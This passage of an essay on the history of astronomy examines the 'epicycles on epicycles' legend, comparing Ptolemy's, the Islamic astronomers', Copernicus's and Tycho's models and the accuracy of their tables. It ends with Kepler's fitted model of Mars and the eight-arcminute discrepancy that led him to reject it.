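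The second argument works for Latin Europe but not for the Islamic world, where astronomers observed a great deal. Al-Battani observed for forty years around AD 900. Astronomers at the Maragha observatory, in north-western Iran, spent twelve years on a new set of tables in the thirteenth century, and Ulugh Beg built another observatory at Samarkand in about 1420. These astronomers mostly used their observations to correct the parameters. Al-Battani, for example, found that the Sun's apogee was no longer where Ptolemy had put it.

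The Moon did need another correction. Besides the irregularities Ptolemy knew, its longitude has one called the variation, which depends only on the Moon's position relative to the Sun and reaches 39.5 arcminutes either way. Ptolemy had tried to correct errors at the same phases with his point N. Tycho Brahe discovered the variation in the sixteenth century. In the nineteenth century the French orientalist Sédillot claimed that Abu'l-Wafa, a tenth-century astronomer in Baghdad, had found it first. Dreyer showed that Abu'l-Wafa was only restating Ptolemy, and that several later writers described the same correction in nearly the same words.

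Adding a term for the variation to Ptolemy's lunar theory would have made it worse. According to Dreyer, the maximum error would have risen to more than a degree, because Ptolemy's own correction already partly covered the same errors. To add the term, Tycho had to change the rest of the theory as well. Correcting the theory was therefore harder than the popular story of adding circles suggests.

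European tables were fitted to observations too little, rather than too much as in the story. Ptolemy fitted his model once, to a handful of observations, and his European successors hardly refitted it for more than a thousand years. Carman found that one wrong parameter caused most of the tables' largest error for Mars.

### Eighty circles against thirty-four

The figure of 34 is Copernicus's own, from the last sentence of the *Commentariolus*, a short sketch of his system that he circulated in manuscript long before *De revolutionibus*. The historian Ernst Zinner thought Copernicus should have included several slow motions he left out, which would have brought the total to 38. In *De revolutionibus* Copernicus used six fewer circles for longitude but added others elsewhere, and Gingerich doubts that Copernicus himself could have given an unambiguous count.

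The 80 probably comes from Girolamo Fracastoro, an Italian physician and astronomer whose *Homocentrica* (1538) used 79 spheres. Berry cited Fracastoro's system as a version of Ptolemy's that needed more circles than Copernicus's. But, as Diagonal Argument explains, all of Fracastoro's spheres are centred on the Earth. He designed his system to do without Ptolemy's eccentrics and epicycles, and it used none.

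The table gives Diagonal Argument's count for the *Almagest* and Copernicus's for the *Commentariolus*. The first column covers only longitudes. The other columns include the planets' movements north and south of the ecliptic, which need their own circles.

| Body | Ptolemy, longitude only | Ptolemy, all motions | Copernicus, all motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun or Earth | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Moon | 3 | 3 | 4 |
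| Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, each | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Venus | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Mercury | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Stars | – | 2 | – |
| Total | 15 | 31 | 34 |

The figure of 31 favors the legend because it counts each planet's equant as a circle. Leaving out the equants and using the simpler scheme for north–south movements in Ptolemy's later book reduces the total to 17. Gingerich thinks the fairest comparison is for longitude alone, where he counts 15 circles for Ptolemy and 18 for Copernicus. Copernicus's extra circles are in his model of Mercury and in the Earth's orbit, where two of them slowly shift the Earth's farthest point from the Sun. Including the corresponding shifts for Mercury and the outer planets brings Copernicus's total to 22.

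Counting solid bodies instead of circles gives larger numbers, such as the 41 in the *Planetary Hypotheses*. Islamic textbooks from the thirteenth century onward illustrated these bodies in detail. In the diagrams that Dreyer reproduces, even the Sun sits in a sphere enclosed by two further pieces, and Mercury has an extra sphere to move its deferent's centre. Dreyer found that the books offered nothing new about how the Moon and planets move, though a reader might take such drawings as evidence that the theory had grown.

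### A wobble in the stars

Evans names one big exception to his rule that nothing was added. The equinoxes, from which astronomers measure longitude, drift slowly westward against the stars. This drift, called precession, increases every star's longitude by about a degree in 72 years. Ptolemy's figure was a degree in a century. When Islamic astronomers measured a faster drift, some accepted both figures and concluded that the rate must change. They explained the change by a slow oscillation of the sphere of the stars, called trepidation. Later writers credited this theory to the ninth-century astronomer Thabit ibn Qurra.

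Trepidation doesn't exist, and the rate of drift had seemed to change only because Ptolemy's figure was wrong. Trepidation comes closest to overfitting of all the changes in this history, because astronomers added a mechanism to match an error in the data. Astronomers at Maragha measured the drift at 51 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute), within about an arcsecond of the true value, but the oscillation stayed in European tables for centuries.

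Trepidation didn't add to the planets' epicycles, because it shifts the longitudes of the stars and planets together and so leaves a planet's loops unchanged. Copernicus kept trepidation and built his own elaborate device to account for it and precession.

### The Tusi couple

Some astronomers did add small circles to the planetary models, and these most resemble the epicycles of legend. They added them to get rid of the equant, which required a sphere to speed up and slow down without any cause.

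Nasir al-Din al-Tusi, who directed the observatory at Maragha, found a way to replace it with circles that all turn at constant speeds. His device, now called the Tusi couple, makes a straight-line motion out of two circular ones:

1. Draw a circle, and inside it a second circle half as wide, touching it.
2. Let the small circle roll around the inside of the large one.
3. Follow one point on the small circle's rim. It moves back and forth along a diameter of the large circle.

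This happens because the centre of the small circle goes round in one direction while the point goes round that centre at the same rate in the other. If both paths have a radius of 3 units and both angles are θ, the sideways movements cancel and the lengthwise ones add up to 3 cos θ + 3 cos θ = 6 cos θ. The point therefore slides back and forth in a straight line, up to 6 units either side of the middle.

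For Mars, the deferent has a radius of 60 units, is centred on the equant and turns uniformly. The couple moves C, the centre of the planet's epicycle, in and out along the deferent's radius, so that C is 54 units from the equant at apogee and 66 at perigee, as in Ptolemy's model. C still moves uniformly as seen from the equant.

Between apogee and perigee, C's path differs from Ptolemy's circle by at most 0.3 units. Seen from the Earth, this changes the longitude of Mars by at most about 25 arcminutes, a little less than the Moon's width. Astronomers who chose the couple over the equant therefore got nearly the same predictions.

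### Ibn al-Shatir's planets

Ibn al-Shatir went further and removed the planets' eccentrics as well. In his model of Mars, the deferent is centred on the Earth and has a radius of 60. The deferent carries an epicycle of radius 9, which carries another of radius 3, which carries the point C. Ptolemy's epicycle, of radius 39.5, is centred on C and carries Mars.

The epicycle of 9 units turns backward at the same rate as the deferent turns forward, so its radius always points in the same direction. By the theorem that Ptolemy proved for the Sun, this has the same effect as moving the Earth 9 units off centre. The epicycle of 3 units brings C 3 units closer at apogee and takes it 3 units farther away at perigee, so C's distance from the Earth is 60 + 9 − 3 = 66 at apogee and 60 − 9 + 3 = 54 at perigee. Both distances again match Ptolemy's, and C follows exactly the same path as it does with the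 Tusi couple.

This model does have epicycles on epicycles, three of them for Mars, but the sizes of the two new ones come from a parameter Ptolemy already had. He had put the deferent's centre 6 units from the Earth, and the new sizes, 9 and 3, are one and a half times that distance and half of it. Finding them required no new observations of Mars, and the model does not match the sky noticeably better than Ptolemy's. Its advantage was that every sphere turned uniformly, which counted as a physical improvement by the standards of the time. It predicted nearly the same distances and brightness for the planet as Ptolemy's model, so astronomers could hardly distinguish the two by observation.

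Adding small circles in this way increased complexity without increasing accuracy, as Kuhn said. But the astronomers who did it weren't trying to correct discrepancies with observations, and European ephemeris-makers didn't use their models.

### Systems without epicycles

Other critics wanted to abandon Ptolemy's devices. In twelfth-century Spain several philosophers, including Averroes, followed Aristotle in holding that a heavenly body could circle only a real central body. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides reported that one of them, Ibn Bajja, had made a system with eccentrics and no epicycles. Maimonides saw no gain in it, because an eccentric also goes round an empty point. Dreyer doubts that Ibn Bajja worked out details such as the Moon's irregularities.

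Fracastoro's 79 spheres were a late product of this way of thinking. Aristotle had used 56, including the sphere of the stars. These systems need so many because each sphere can only rotate about its own axis, and all the irregularities have to come from combining rotations around a single centre. Like the spheres of Eudoxus, they also do not explain why Mars brightens. The criticism of having too many parts applies better to these systems than to Ptolemy's, and their designers accepted the extra parts for the sake of physical principle.

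### Was there a crisis?

Besides the number of circles, Kuhn cites three complaints about Ptolemaic astronomy as evidence of a crisis. Alfonso X is supposed to have said that he could have given God good advice at the Creation. Domenico da Novara, who worked with Copernicus, thought that no system so cumbersome and inaccurate could be true of nature. Copernicus wrote in the preface to *De revolutionibus* that the tradition he inherited had produced a monster.

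The remark attributed to Alfonso is weak evidence. Even if he made it, he cannot have been complaining about added epicycles, because the tables that bear his name have none. Novara's opinion is better evidence that a competent astronomer was dissatisfied, though Kuhn doesn't say in his summary which parts Novara found cumbersome.

Copernicus's monster is assembled from well-drawn hands, feet and a head that don't belong together. Gingerich takes this as a complaint that Ptolemy's theory doesn't fix the size of one planet's circles relative to another's. That had been true since AD 150, so if it was a crisis, it was already fourteen centuries old. Gingerich's reading seems the better one, since Copernicus says in the same passage that the astronomers had failed to find the design of the universe and the "fixed symmetry of its parts".

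According to Counterbalance, Copernicus knew that in 1503 Saturn was a degree and a half ahead of the place the tables predicted and Mars two degrees behind. A defender of Kuhn could cite these errors, but Copernicus never gave them as a reason for his new system, and changing to a Sun-centred arrangement would not by itself have corrected them. Kuhn himself grants that Copernicus's system was neither simpler nor more accurate than Ptolemy's.

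A stronger defence relies on the rival systems. Kuhn regarded the multiplication of versions of a theory as a typical symptom of crisis, and Fracastoro published his spheres only five years before *De revolutionibus* appeared. The Church also wanted to reform the calendar, which required a reliable theory of precession, and Gingerich agrees that difficulties with precession and trepidation spurred Copernicus's thinking. The discontent was therefore real and partly technical, but it is less clear that it was growing. Astronomers had been objecting to the equant and philosophers to epicycles for centuries, and their objections concerned the content of the theory, whereas Kuhn placed the failure of technical problem-solving at the core of the crisis.

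Kokowski (2023), in *A Critical Comment on T.S. Kuhn's Views about the So-called Copernican Revolution*, regards Kuhn's reading of Copernicus as the basis of Kuhn's general scheme of scientific development, so the dispute matters beyond astronomy. The scheme could still hold without this example, because Kuhn had others, including oxygen and relativity.

Tao's version is easier to repair. He used the story to show that a correct theory may at first look worse than a wrong one that has had time to become complete. Ptolemy's theory was already complete in this sense in the *Almagest*, so Tao's argument holds without a thousand years of fixes.

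Without a crisis in astronomy to explain why Copernicus came when he did, Gingerich looks to changes outside the field, above all printing. As a student in Kraków, Copernicus could buy his own printed copy of the Alfonsine Tables and annotate it. He later obtained Regiomontanus's summary of the *Almagest*, which he paraphrased closely in many passages of *De revolutionibus*, and then the first full printed edition of the *Almagest*, published in 1515.

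## Copernicus: a better explanation with no better predictions

Copernicus had the Earth move but kept most of Ptolemy's geometry. Seen from the Earth, his planets follow nearly the same paths as Ptolemy's, so the new arrangement could not by itself improve predictions of their longitudes. It did explain several regularities that Ptolemy had built into his models without explaining them.

### One orbit seen from another

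Let *P* be the arrow from the Sun to a planet and *E* the arrow from the Sun to the Earth. An astronomer on the Earth sees the planet in the direction of the arrow

*P* − *E*.

The arrow −*E* runs from the Earth to the Sun, so going along *P* and then along −*E* leads from the Earth to Mars. *P* turns once in 687 days, as the line to C does in Ptolemy's model, and traces out the deferent. −*E* turns once a year and carries Mars around the epicycle. Mars's epicycle is therefore the Earth's orbit as it appears from the Earth. This also explains the parallel lines in Ptolemy's models, because the line from C to Mars is the line from the Earth to the Sun, shifted to start at C.

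For Venus, *E* is the longer arrow. The arrow −*E* comes first and runs from the Earth to the Sun, and *P* then runs from the Sun to Venus. Venus's deferent is the Earth's orbit, and its epicycle is Venus's own orbit.

If this is right, Ptolemy's epicycle and deferent should have the same proportions as the two real orbits. For Mars, he gave the epicycle a radius of 39.5 and the deferent a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. The Earth's orbit is 0.656 times as wide as Mars's. The table converts each of his ratios into a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance set to 1.

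| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle (deferent = 60) | Implied distance from the Sun | Modern distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 22.5 | 0.375 | 0.387 |
| Venus | 43.2 | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Mars | 39.5 | 1.519 | 1.524 |
| Jupiter | 11.5 | 5.22 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 6.5 | 9.23 | 9.54 |

The errors are about 3 per cent for Mercury and Saturn and half a per cent or less for the rest. Goddu does the reverse calculation, starting from radii given by Evans, and gets epicycles of 39.2 for Mars, 11.5 for Jupiter and 6.3 for Saturn.

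Copernicus kept Ptolemy's proportions almost unchanged. *On the Revolutions*, the English version of *De revolutionibus*, puts Mars between 1.374 and 1.666 times as far from the centre as the Earth is. The average is 1.520, and Ptolemy's epicycle gives 1.519.

### What one assumption explained

Ptolemy had to set each of these features separately, whereas Copernicus could derive them from the Earth's motion:

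- The epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn keep time with the Sun because all three are the Earth's orbit.
- Mars, Jupiter and Saturn move backward only at opposition because that is when the Earth overtakes them.
- Mercury and Venus stay near the Sun because their orbits lie inside the Earth's. With an orbit 0.72 times as wide as ours, Venus can never appear more than about 46 degrees from the Sun.
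- The orbits have definite sizes relative to one another.

Ptolemy could relate the sizes of different planets' circles only through his nested shells, which give the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn radii of about 3,300, 2,200 and 1,800 Earth radii. If all three epicycles represent the Earth's orbit, they must have the same radius, equal to the Sun's distance, which Ptolemy put at 1,210 Earth radii. Making them equal fixes every other distance. Copernicus wrote that nothing in the heavens could then shift "without disrupting the remaining parts".

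Copernicus also connected a planet's loops with its distance. The Earth's orbit looks smaller from a more distant planet, so that planet makes smaller loops. A distant planet also moves slowly, so the Earth catches up with it again sooner. Mars makes loops of about 16 degrees every 780 days, Jupiter about 10 degrees every 399 days, and Saturn about 7 degrees every 378 days. In Ptolemy's theory the size of the epicycle and the speed of its centre are separate parameters, so a slow planet could have had large loops.

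Two separate kinds of data give the same order for the planets. The epicycles give the distances in the table, and the periods increase in the same order. Copernicus gives the periods as 80 days for Mercury, nine months for Venus, a year for the Earth, and 2, 12 and 30 years for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. On an Earth-centred view, the Sun, Mercury and Venus all take a year on average to go round the ecliptic, so astronomers could not order them by period, and they had long disagreed about where the three belonged.

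In *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus*, Gingerich quotes Georg Joachim Rheticus, the young professor who persuaded Copernicus to publish, as writing that the phenomena were linked "as by a golden chain". Rheticus also conceded that someone who considered only the Sun and the Moon might still deny that the Earth moves.

### The small epicycles that stayed

Putting the Sun in the middle removes the large epicycles, but Mars still moves unevenly around the Sun. Copernicus replaced the equant by moving each orbit off centre and adding a small epicycle, much as Ibn al-Shatir had done. In Copernicus's model, Mars's distance from the Sun varies by 9.6 per cent either side of the average, compared with a true figure of 9.3 per cent. In Ptolemy's model, the distance from the Earth to the centre of Mars's epicycle varies by 10 per cent.

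Copernicus also measured the planets' orbits from the centre of the Earth's orbit, a point near the Sun, instead of from the Sun itself. Some readers thought his whole book was very close to Ptolemy's. Blair mentions in *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System* that the mathematician François Viète saw Copernicus as a paraphraser of Ptolemy.

Copernicus also had little new data. According to Gingerich, he had only the several dozen ancient observations in the *Almagest*, which were barely enough to set the parameters, so he had to treat them as perfect. He changed Ptolemy's eccentricities and apogees only a little and reset the planets' starting positions, which Gingerich compares to resetting the hands of a clock that still has a faulty mechanism.

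### Comparing the tables

Johannes Stadius published the first major ephemerides based on Copernicus's parameters. Gingerich found that their errors reached about the same size as those in Stoeffler's ephemerides. Stoeffler's predicted positions for Mars were sometimes off by 5 degrees, and the Copernican error for Mars was nearly as large in 1625, as Kepler complained.

Tycho Brahe made the only large set of sixteenth-century comparisons between the tables' predictions and observations. In his notebooks for 1564 to 1601, he repeatedly compared his own observations with positions from the Alfonsine Tables and the Prutenic Tables, which Erasmus Reinhold had computed from *De revolutionibus*. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects all 301 of his longitude comparisons. The table shows how often each prediction was closer to his observation, excluding the seven ties.

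| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemaic tables closer | Copernican tables closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 |

For latitude, a planet's distance north or south of the ecliptic, the Ptolemaic tables did better, in 118 comparisons out of 198.

These counts exaggerate the number of independent tests, because an error in a table lasts for weeks or months. Of the 16 nights when the Ptolemaic tables did better on Saturn, 15 come from the first months of 1600, when the two predictions differed by at most 5 arcminutes. But the Copernican advantage for Mars remains when the nights are grouped by year. The Copernican tables did better in 13 of 15 years, typically by more than a degree. Gingerich's statement that Copernicus "scarcely improved the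 predictions" is therefore too harsh about Mars, though it is right about the largest errors. On 10 August 1593, with Mars at opposition, the Ptolemaic prediction was 5.3 degrees too far east and the Copernican one 4.1 degrees too far west.

Astronomers had an observational reason to adopt the Copernican tables. *Inference* concludes that they also had a purely observational reason to adopt the theory, but the subtraction above turns any set of Copernican longitudes into an Earth-centred model that gives the same longitudes. The improvement in the tables must therefore come from the parameters, which Copernicus had updated.

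The Copernican tables predicted most of the lunar eclipses that Tycho checked more accurately than the Alfonsine tables did. For the eclipse of September 1578, the Copernican prediction for the middle of the eclipse was 8 minutes off, and the Alfonsine one was 58 minutes off. But the Moon goes round the Earth in both systems, so the Earth's motion cannot explain the improvement.

### What a moving Earth cost

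Copernicus still had to explain why the stars showed no parallax, and he said they were too far away. Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, credits the philosopher Neil Thomason with an observation that partly supports him. Astronomers measure a planet's loops against the stars. If the stars lay just beyond Saturn, they would shift almost as much as Saturn does, and Saturn would hardly seem to loop. On Copernicus's theory, Saturn's visible loops therefore imply that the stars are much farther away than Saturn.

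The planets' motions don't show that the stars are as far away as Copernicus's theory required. Tycho Brahe's instruments were accurate to about an arcminute, and he found no yearly shift in the stars' positions. If the Earth orbits the Sun, the stars must therefore be at least about 700 times as far away as Saturn, so that the Earth's whole orbit would look less than an arcminute wide from a star. Tycho objected that this would make the stars absurdly large. Bright stars seemed to be an arcminute or more across, so at that distance they would have to be wider than the Earth's orbit. The apparent widths come from the eye and from the way light spreads, but astronomers didn't know this.

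Copernicus had no theory of motion to explain why people on a moving Earth don't feel it move. Besides his objection about the clouds, Ptolemy had argued that a spinning Earth would fly apart. Copernicus answered that the Earth's rotation is natural, and that natural motions don't destroy things. He added that the air near the ground shares the Earth's rotation, and that a falling stone combines a straight motion with a circular one. He also said that if speed were the danger, the sphere of the stars would be in more danger, because it is far larger and would have to turn once a day.

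The point about the stars is good. In the rest, Copernicus mostly asserts what he needed to be true, although his account of the falling stone is close to correct. Aristotle had explained weight as a tendency to move to the centre of the universe, which no longer worked if the Earth was somewhere else. Copernicus suggested that gravity is a natural desire of parts to gather into a globe, and that the Sun, the Moon and the planets have it too.

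Copernicus also gave the Earth a third motion, a yearly turning of its axis. He thought this was needed to keep the axis pointing in the same direction while the Earth went round the Sun, though a spinning body does this without help. But by making the period of this motion slightly different from a year, he correctly explained precession as a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis.

### Tycho's system

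By 1600 only about a dozen astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves. Tycho had not, but he wanted the advantages of Copernicus's arrangement. In his own system the Moon and the Sun go round a stationary Earth, and the other planets go round the Sun.

Subtracting the Earth's position, *E*, from every position in Copernicus's system gives Tycho's. The Sun, the Earth and the planets always have the same distances and directions from one another in both systems, so observing their positions could not show which system was right. Only observations of the stars could, and astronomers' failure to detect the yearly shift in the stars' positions that Copernicus's system predicted favoured Tycho.

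In Tycho's system the path of Mars crosses the Sun's path, because Mars at opposition is closer to us than the Sun is. Solid shells could not cross this way, but Tycho did not believe in them, since he had found that the comet of 1577 passed among the planets. According to Schuster (2020), Tycho's theory was more successful than Ptolemy's or Copernicus's in the first fifty years after Copernicus's death.

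### The phases of Venus

Ptolemy placed Venus's entire epicycle between the Earth and the Sun, so the side of Venus lit by the Sun would always be turned mostly away from us. With the distances in the *Planetary Hypotheses*, no more than about a third of Venus's disc would ever appear lit. If Venus goes round the Sun, as both Copernicus and Tycho held, it should look small and nearly round on the far side of the Sun and become a large crescent as it approaches our side.

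The idea of this test was much older than the telescope. Copernicus reported that Plato's followers put Venus and Mercury beyond the Sun because, if they were nearer than the Sun, they would look half lit or at least not fully round. Those who put them nearer replied that the planets might shine by their own light, or by sunlight absorbed throughout their bodies. No one could settle the question with the naked eye.

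In the last months of 1610 Galileo watched Venus through a telescope as it changed from a small, nearly round disc to a half disc and then to a crescent. Mark Graubard wrote, in a passage quoted in *The Copernican Episode*, that the phases "disproved Ptolemy, but not Brahe". They ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not his circles, because an astronomer could keep the epicycle and deferent of Venus in the same proportion and enlarge both until the centre of the epicycle lay on the Sun. Venus would then move as it does in Tycho Brahe's system, and its predicted longitudes would not change.

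### Was there evidence for Copernicus before Kepler?

Historians and philosophers disagree about whether an astronomer in 1600 had any good evidence that Copernicus was right. Duhem thought not, and Crupi quotes his conclusion that logic was on the side of Osiander and Cardinal Bellarmine, who treated the moving Earth as a device for calculation, rather than Kepler and Galileo. Duhem admired an argument that the Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius made in 1581. Clavius wrote that Copernicus's success was no surprise, because Copernicus already knew the right answers from Ptolemy's circles and a clever man can always find false premises that lead to a true conclusion.

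Smith (2014), in *Philosophy 167*, a lecture course at Tufts University, also says there were no empirical grounds for preferring Copernicus, whose astronomy is a mathematical transformation of Ptolemy's. He thinks Copernicus won people over because his explanation of why planets appear to move backward also answered several other questions "for free". Smith finds this appeal reasonable but not empirical.

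In the same lecture Smith suggested that an interlocking system at least offers more chances to prove it wrong. He withdrew the idea when a listener objected that a transformation of Ptolemy's theory must be exactly as easy to refute as the original. The objection is correct for longitudes but not for distances. Copernicus's theory fixes the distances, on which the phases of Venus depend, while Ptolemy's models leave them open until someone adds an assumption such as the nested shells.

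Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued in *Why did Copernicus's research programme supersede Ptolemy's?* (1975) that facts astronomers had known for centuries supported Copernicus's theory from the start. They held that a known fact can support a theory as strongly as a new one if its author did not build the theory to fit that fact. Thomason objected in 1992 that Copernicus certainly set out to explain the planets' backward motion, so by this standard that motion could not count as support. He also criticized them for ignoring Tycho, but he accepted that the relative sizes of the loops counted, since they don't seem to have guided Copernicus.

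Crupi tries to rescue their argument by leaving out what Copernicus had in mind. In his version, a fact F strongly supports a theory T if three conditions hold:

- F follows from T together with some other observed facts, E.
- F does not follow from T alone.
- E and F are logically independent.

A theory gains support by connecting facts that would otherwise be separate. Crupi compares the bare assumptions of each system, without specific sizes or speeds. If the Earth and the planets circle the Sun, and those farther out take longer, an astronomer can use the interval between a planet's conjunctions with the Sun (when it lies in the Sun's direction) to infer whether it can ever reach opposition. The bare Earth-centred assumptions don't allow this inference. The full Ptolemaic theory gives the right answer, but only because Ptolemy set its parameters to produce it. Crupi lists nine facts of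 this kind.

This answers Clavius well, because cleverness explains how Copernicus could match the known facts but not why his assumptions let him derive some of them from others. Kepler made much the same reply in 1596, saying that someone who puts the Sun at the centre is able "to infer one phenomenon from another".

Crupi's nine facts are not all independent, though. He counts how often the outer planets move backward and how often they are in conjunction as separate facts. But these planets move backward only at opposition, and there is exactly one opposition between one conjunction and the next, so backward motion and conjunction must happen equally often.

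He also says that the bare Copernican assumptions entail backward motion, which is not quite right. Mars appears to move backward only because the Earth travels faster along its orbit. If Mars kept its period of 1.88 years but had an orbit more than 1.88 times as wide as the Earth's, it would travel faster than the Earth and never appear to move backward. The argument therefore requires the further assumption that planets farther out travel more slowly, which is true and easy to add.

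Tycho's system is a more serious difficulty. Crupi treats it as a version of Ptolemy's because each planet follows the same path around the Earth in both. But we could just as fairly take Tycho's basic assumptions to be that the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Most of the nine facts then follow just as they do for Copernicus. These facts are good evidence that the planets circle the Sun, but they hardly bear on whether the Earth does.

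The best evidence in 1600 that the Earth moves was probably the order of the planets' periods. The Earth's year falls between the periods of Venus and Mars, just as its distance from the Sun falls between theirs. In Tycho's system the year is the time the Sun takes to go round the Earth, so there is no reason for it to fit into the series of planetary periods. But this one coincidence was weak evidence when astronomers could detect no shift in the stars and had no physics for a moving Earth.

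Crupi raises another problem for his own side. The Greeks knew nearly all of these facts in the time of Aristarchus, so if the facts were strong evidence, astronomers should have accepted Aristarchus's theory. Crupi is drawn to the historian Lucio Russo's view that they did, and that Hipparchus developed it. Russo relies on traces in later Roman writers. Seneca, for example, reports that some people say the planets only seem to stop, as ships under full sail can seem to stand still. Crupi admits that this view is far from mainstream. A simpler answer is that the Greeks had the same scientific objections to a moving Earth as Tycho did, and could reasonably think these outweighed the theory's advantages.

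Smith argues that astronomers were right to take up Copernicus's theory, whether or not it was well supported. He thinks researchers should adopt a claim as a working hypothesis if it lets them use evidence to address questions they could not test before, as long as they would soon find out if it was misleading them. Copernicus's theory made it possible to measure distances by triangulation. Mars returns to the same place in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is at a different place in its own orbit, so two sightings 687 days apart give two lines that cross at Mars. The method works equally well in Tycho's system, because it needs only the positions of Mars and the Earth relative to the Sun. Kepler used it on Tycho's observations.

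## Kepler's Mars: an accurate model that he rejected

Around 1601 Johannes Kepler built a model of Mars that gave the planet's longitude, as seen from the Sun, to within about 2 arcminutes. He then showed that the model was false because it put Mars at the wrong distances from the Sun.

### Tycho's observations

Kepler used Tycho Brahe's observations both to build the model and to refute it. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025) puts the accuracy of the observations available to Ptolemy and Copernicus at about 10 arcminutes. Tycho's were rarely off by more than 4 arcminutes and were often accurate to within 1.

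Tycho also followed each planet around its whole orbit, whereas earlier astronomers had mostly observed planets at moments that answered a question they already had, such as oppositions. In the dedication of *Astronomia nova* (1990 edition), Kepler credits him with nearly twenty years of almost continuous nights spent observing Mars.

When Kepler joined Tycho in 1600, Tycho already had a theory that matched Mars's longitudes at opposition to about 2 arcminutes. It failed for latitudes and for positions away from opposition.

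Copernicus and Tycho had measured planetary motions from the mean Sun, which is an empty point. Kepler measured them from the Sun itself because he thought the Sun drove the planets and an empty point could not. Tycho objected that the mean Sun already gave good longitudes. According to the lecture notes in Tufts University's *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), Kepler replied that this agreement could mislead. The two choices give nearly the same position for Mars at opposition, but at other times the positions they give can differ by more than a degree.

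The change first helped with latitudes. Earlier theories had made the planes of the orbits rock back and forth. Using the true Sun, Kepler found that Mars stays in one plane, which passes through the Sun and is tilted 1°50′ from the plane of the Earth's orbit.

### Fitting the model

Kepler then tried a circular orbit with an equant. Ptolemy had put the circle's centre halfway between the equant and the point from which he measured the motion. Kepler let the centre fall anywhere on the line between the equant and the Sun. That left four unknowns: the centre's distances from the Sun and from the equant, the direction of aphelion (the point farthest from the Sun) and a date when Mars was there.

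He needed four observations and chose the oppositions of 1587, 1591, 1593 and 1595. At opposition the Earth lies between the Sun and Mars, so Mars has the same longitude from both. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Guess the direction of aphelion and the date when Mars was there.
2. Mars turns steadily as seen from the equant, so the guess and the four dates give four directions from the equant. The observations give four directions from the Sun.
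3. Mars must be where each pair of lines crosses, which gives four points.
4. If the points do not lie on a circle, change the direction of aphelion and repeat.
5. If the centre of the circle is not on the line from the Sun to the equant, change the date and start again.

Kepler asked any reader who found this method of calculation wearisome to pity him, since he had gone through it at least seventy times. Gingerich later programmed the method and needed only nine trials. He concluded from Kepler's manuscripts that the seventy trials were probably spread over about five solutions, as Kepler kept improving his data.

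Taking the orbit's radius as 100,000, Kepler calculated that its centre was 11,332 from the Sun and the equant was 7,232 beyond the centre. On Ptolemy's scale, where the radius is 60, these distances are 6.8 and 4.3, whereas Ptolemy used 6 for both.

Four adjustable numbers will match four observations whether or not the model is right. But Kepler had eight more oppositions, two of which he had observed himself. The Tufts University notes give an average error of about 50 arcseconds for these eight, with a largest error of 2 arcminutes 12 arcseconds. The eight were not a fully independent test, since Kepler checked successive solutions against them as he worked. Even so, a model fitted to four oppositions had predicted eight others about as well as Tycho could measure them.

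### Testing the distances

Kepler had not used the latitudes of Mars in the fit, and they depend on distance. At opposition we are closer to Mars than the Sun is, so we see it farther above or below the ecliptic than an observer on the Sun would. The closer Mars is to us, the bigger the difference.

By modern figures, Mars at its closest approach to the Sun lies about 1°48′ south of the ecliptic as seen from the Sun. If it is also at opposition, we see it about 6°40′ south. With the distance from Kepler's model, it would appear about 7°06′ south, an error of about 26 arcminutes, although the model gave longitudes to within 2 arcminutes.

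Kepler expressed the distance from the Sun to the orbit's centre as a fraction of the orbit's radius, called the eccentricity. The latitudes gave an eccentricity between 0.08000 and 0.09943, and the model's 0.11332 is 14 to 42 per cent larger. These percentages are errors in the eccentricity. The model's distances from the Sun to Mars were wrong by about 2 per cent, although *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, on the website Kepler's Discovery, gives the 14 to 42 per cent as errors in those distances.

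Observations away from opposition, when the Sun, the Earth and Mars form a triangle, gave Kepler a separate check. He took the direction of the Earth from the Sun from Tycho's theory, that of Mars from the Sun from his own model, and that of Mars from the Earth by observation. The Earth's distance from the Sun set the scale, so he could calculate how far away Mars was. These distances again put the centre of the orbit near the midpoint between the Sun and the equant, whereas his model had put it 61 per cent of the way from the Sun.

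Half of Kepler's total, 18,564, gives an eccentricity of 0.0928. The true value was 0.0930.

### Eight arcminutes

Kepler moved the centre to the midpoint, as Ptolemy had done, and this corrected the distances. But it produced errors in longitude of up to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

Earlier astronomers would have accepted an error of 8 arcminutes. Kepler noted that Ptolemy did not claim to do better than 10. The nineteenth-century historian Whewell reports that Copernicus told Rheticus he would be as delighted with an accuracy of 10 arcminutes as Pythagoras was with his theorem. Kepler wrote that God had given the world such a careful observer in Tycho that nobody could ignore the discrepancy. He said those 8 arcminutes "will have led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy".

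He concluded that the orbit was not a circle, or that no fixed equant existed, or both.

A modern calculation shows how easily the equant model's error could have gone unnoticed. For a small eccentricity *e*, a circle with its equant placed as in Ptolemy's model gives longitudes within about *e*²/4 radians of the true ones. The maximum error is 7.4 arcminutes for Mars, less than 3 for Jupiter and Saturn, and about a quarter of an arcminute for the Earth. Mercury's error would be much larger, but Mercury is hard to observe. *Had the planet mars not existed* (2009) seems right to argue that without Mars, or with coarser observations, the equant would have remained the standard model for some time.

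### Why a false model worked

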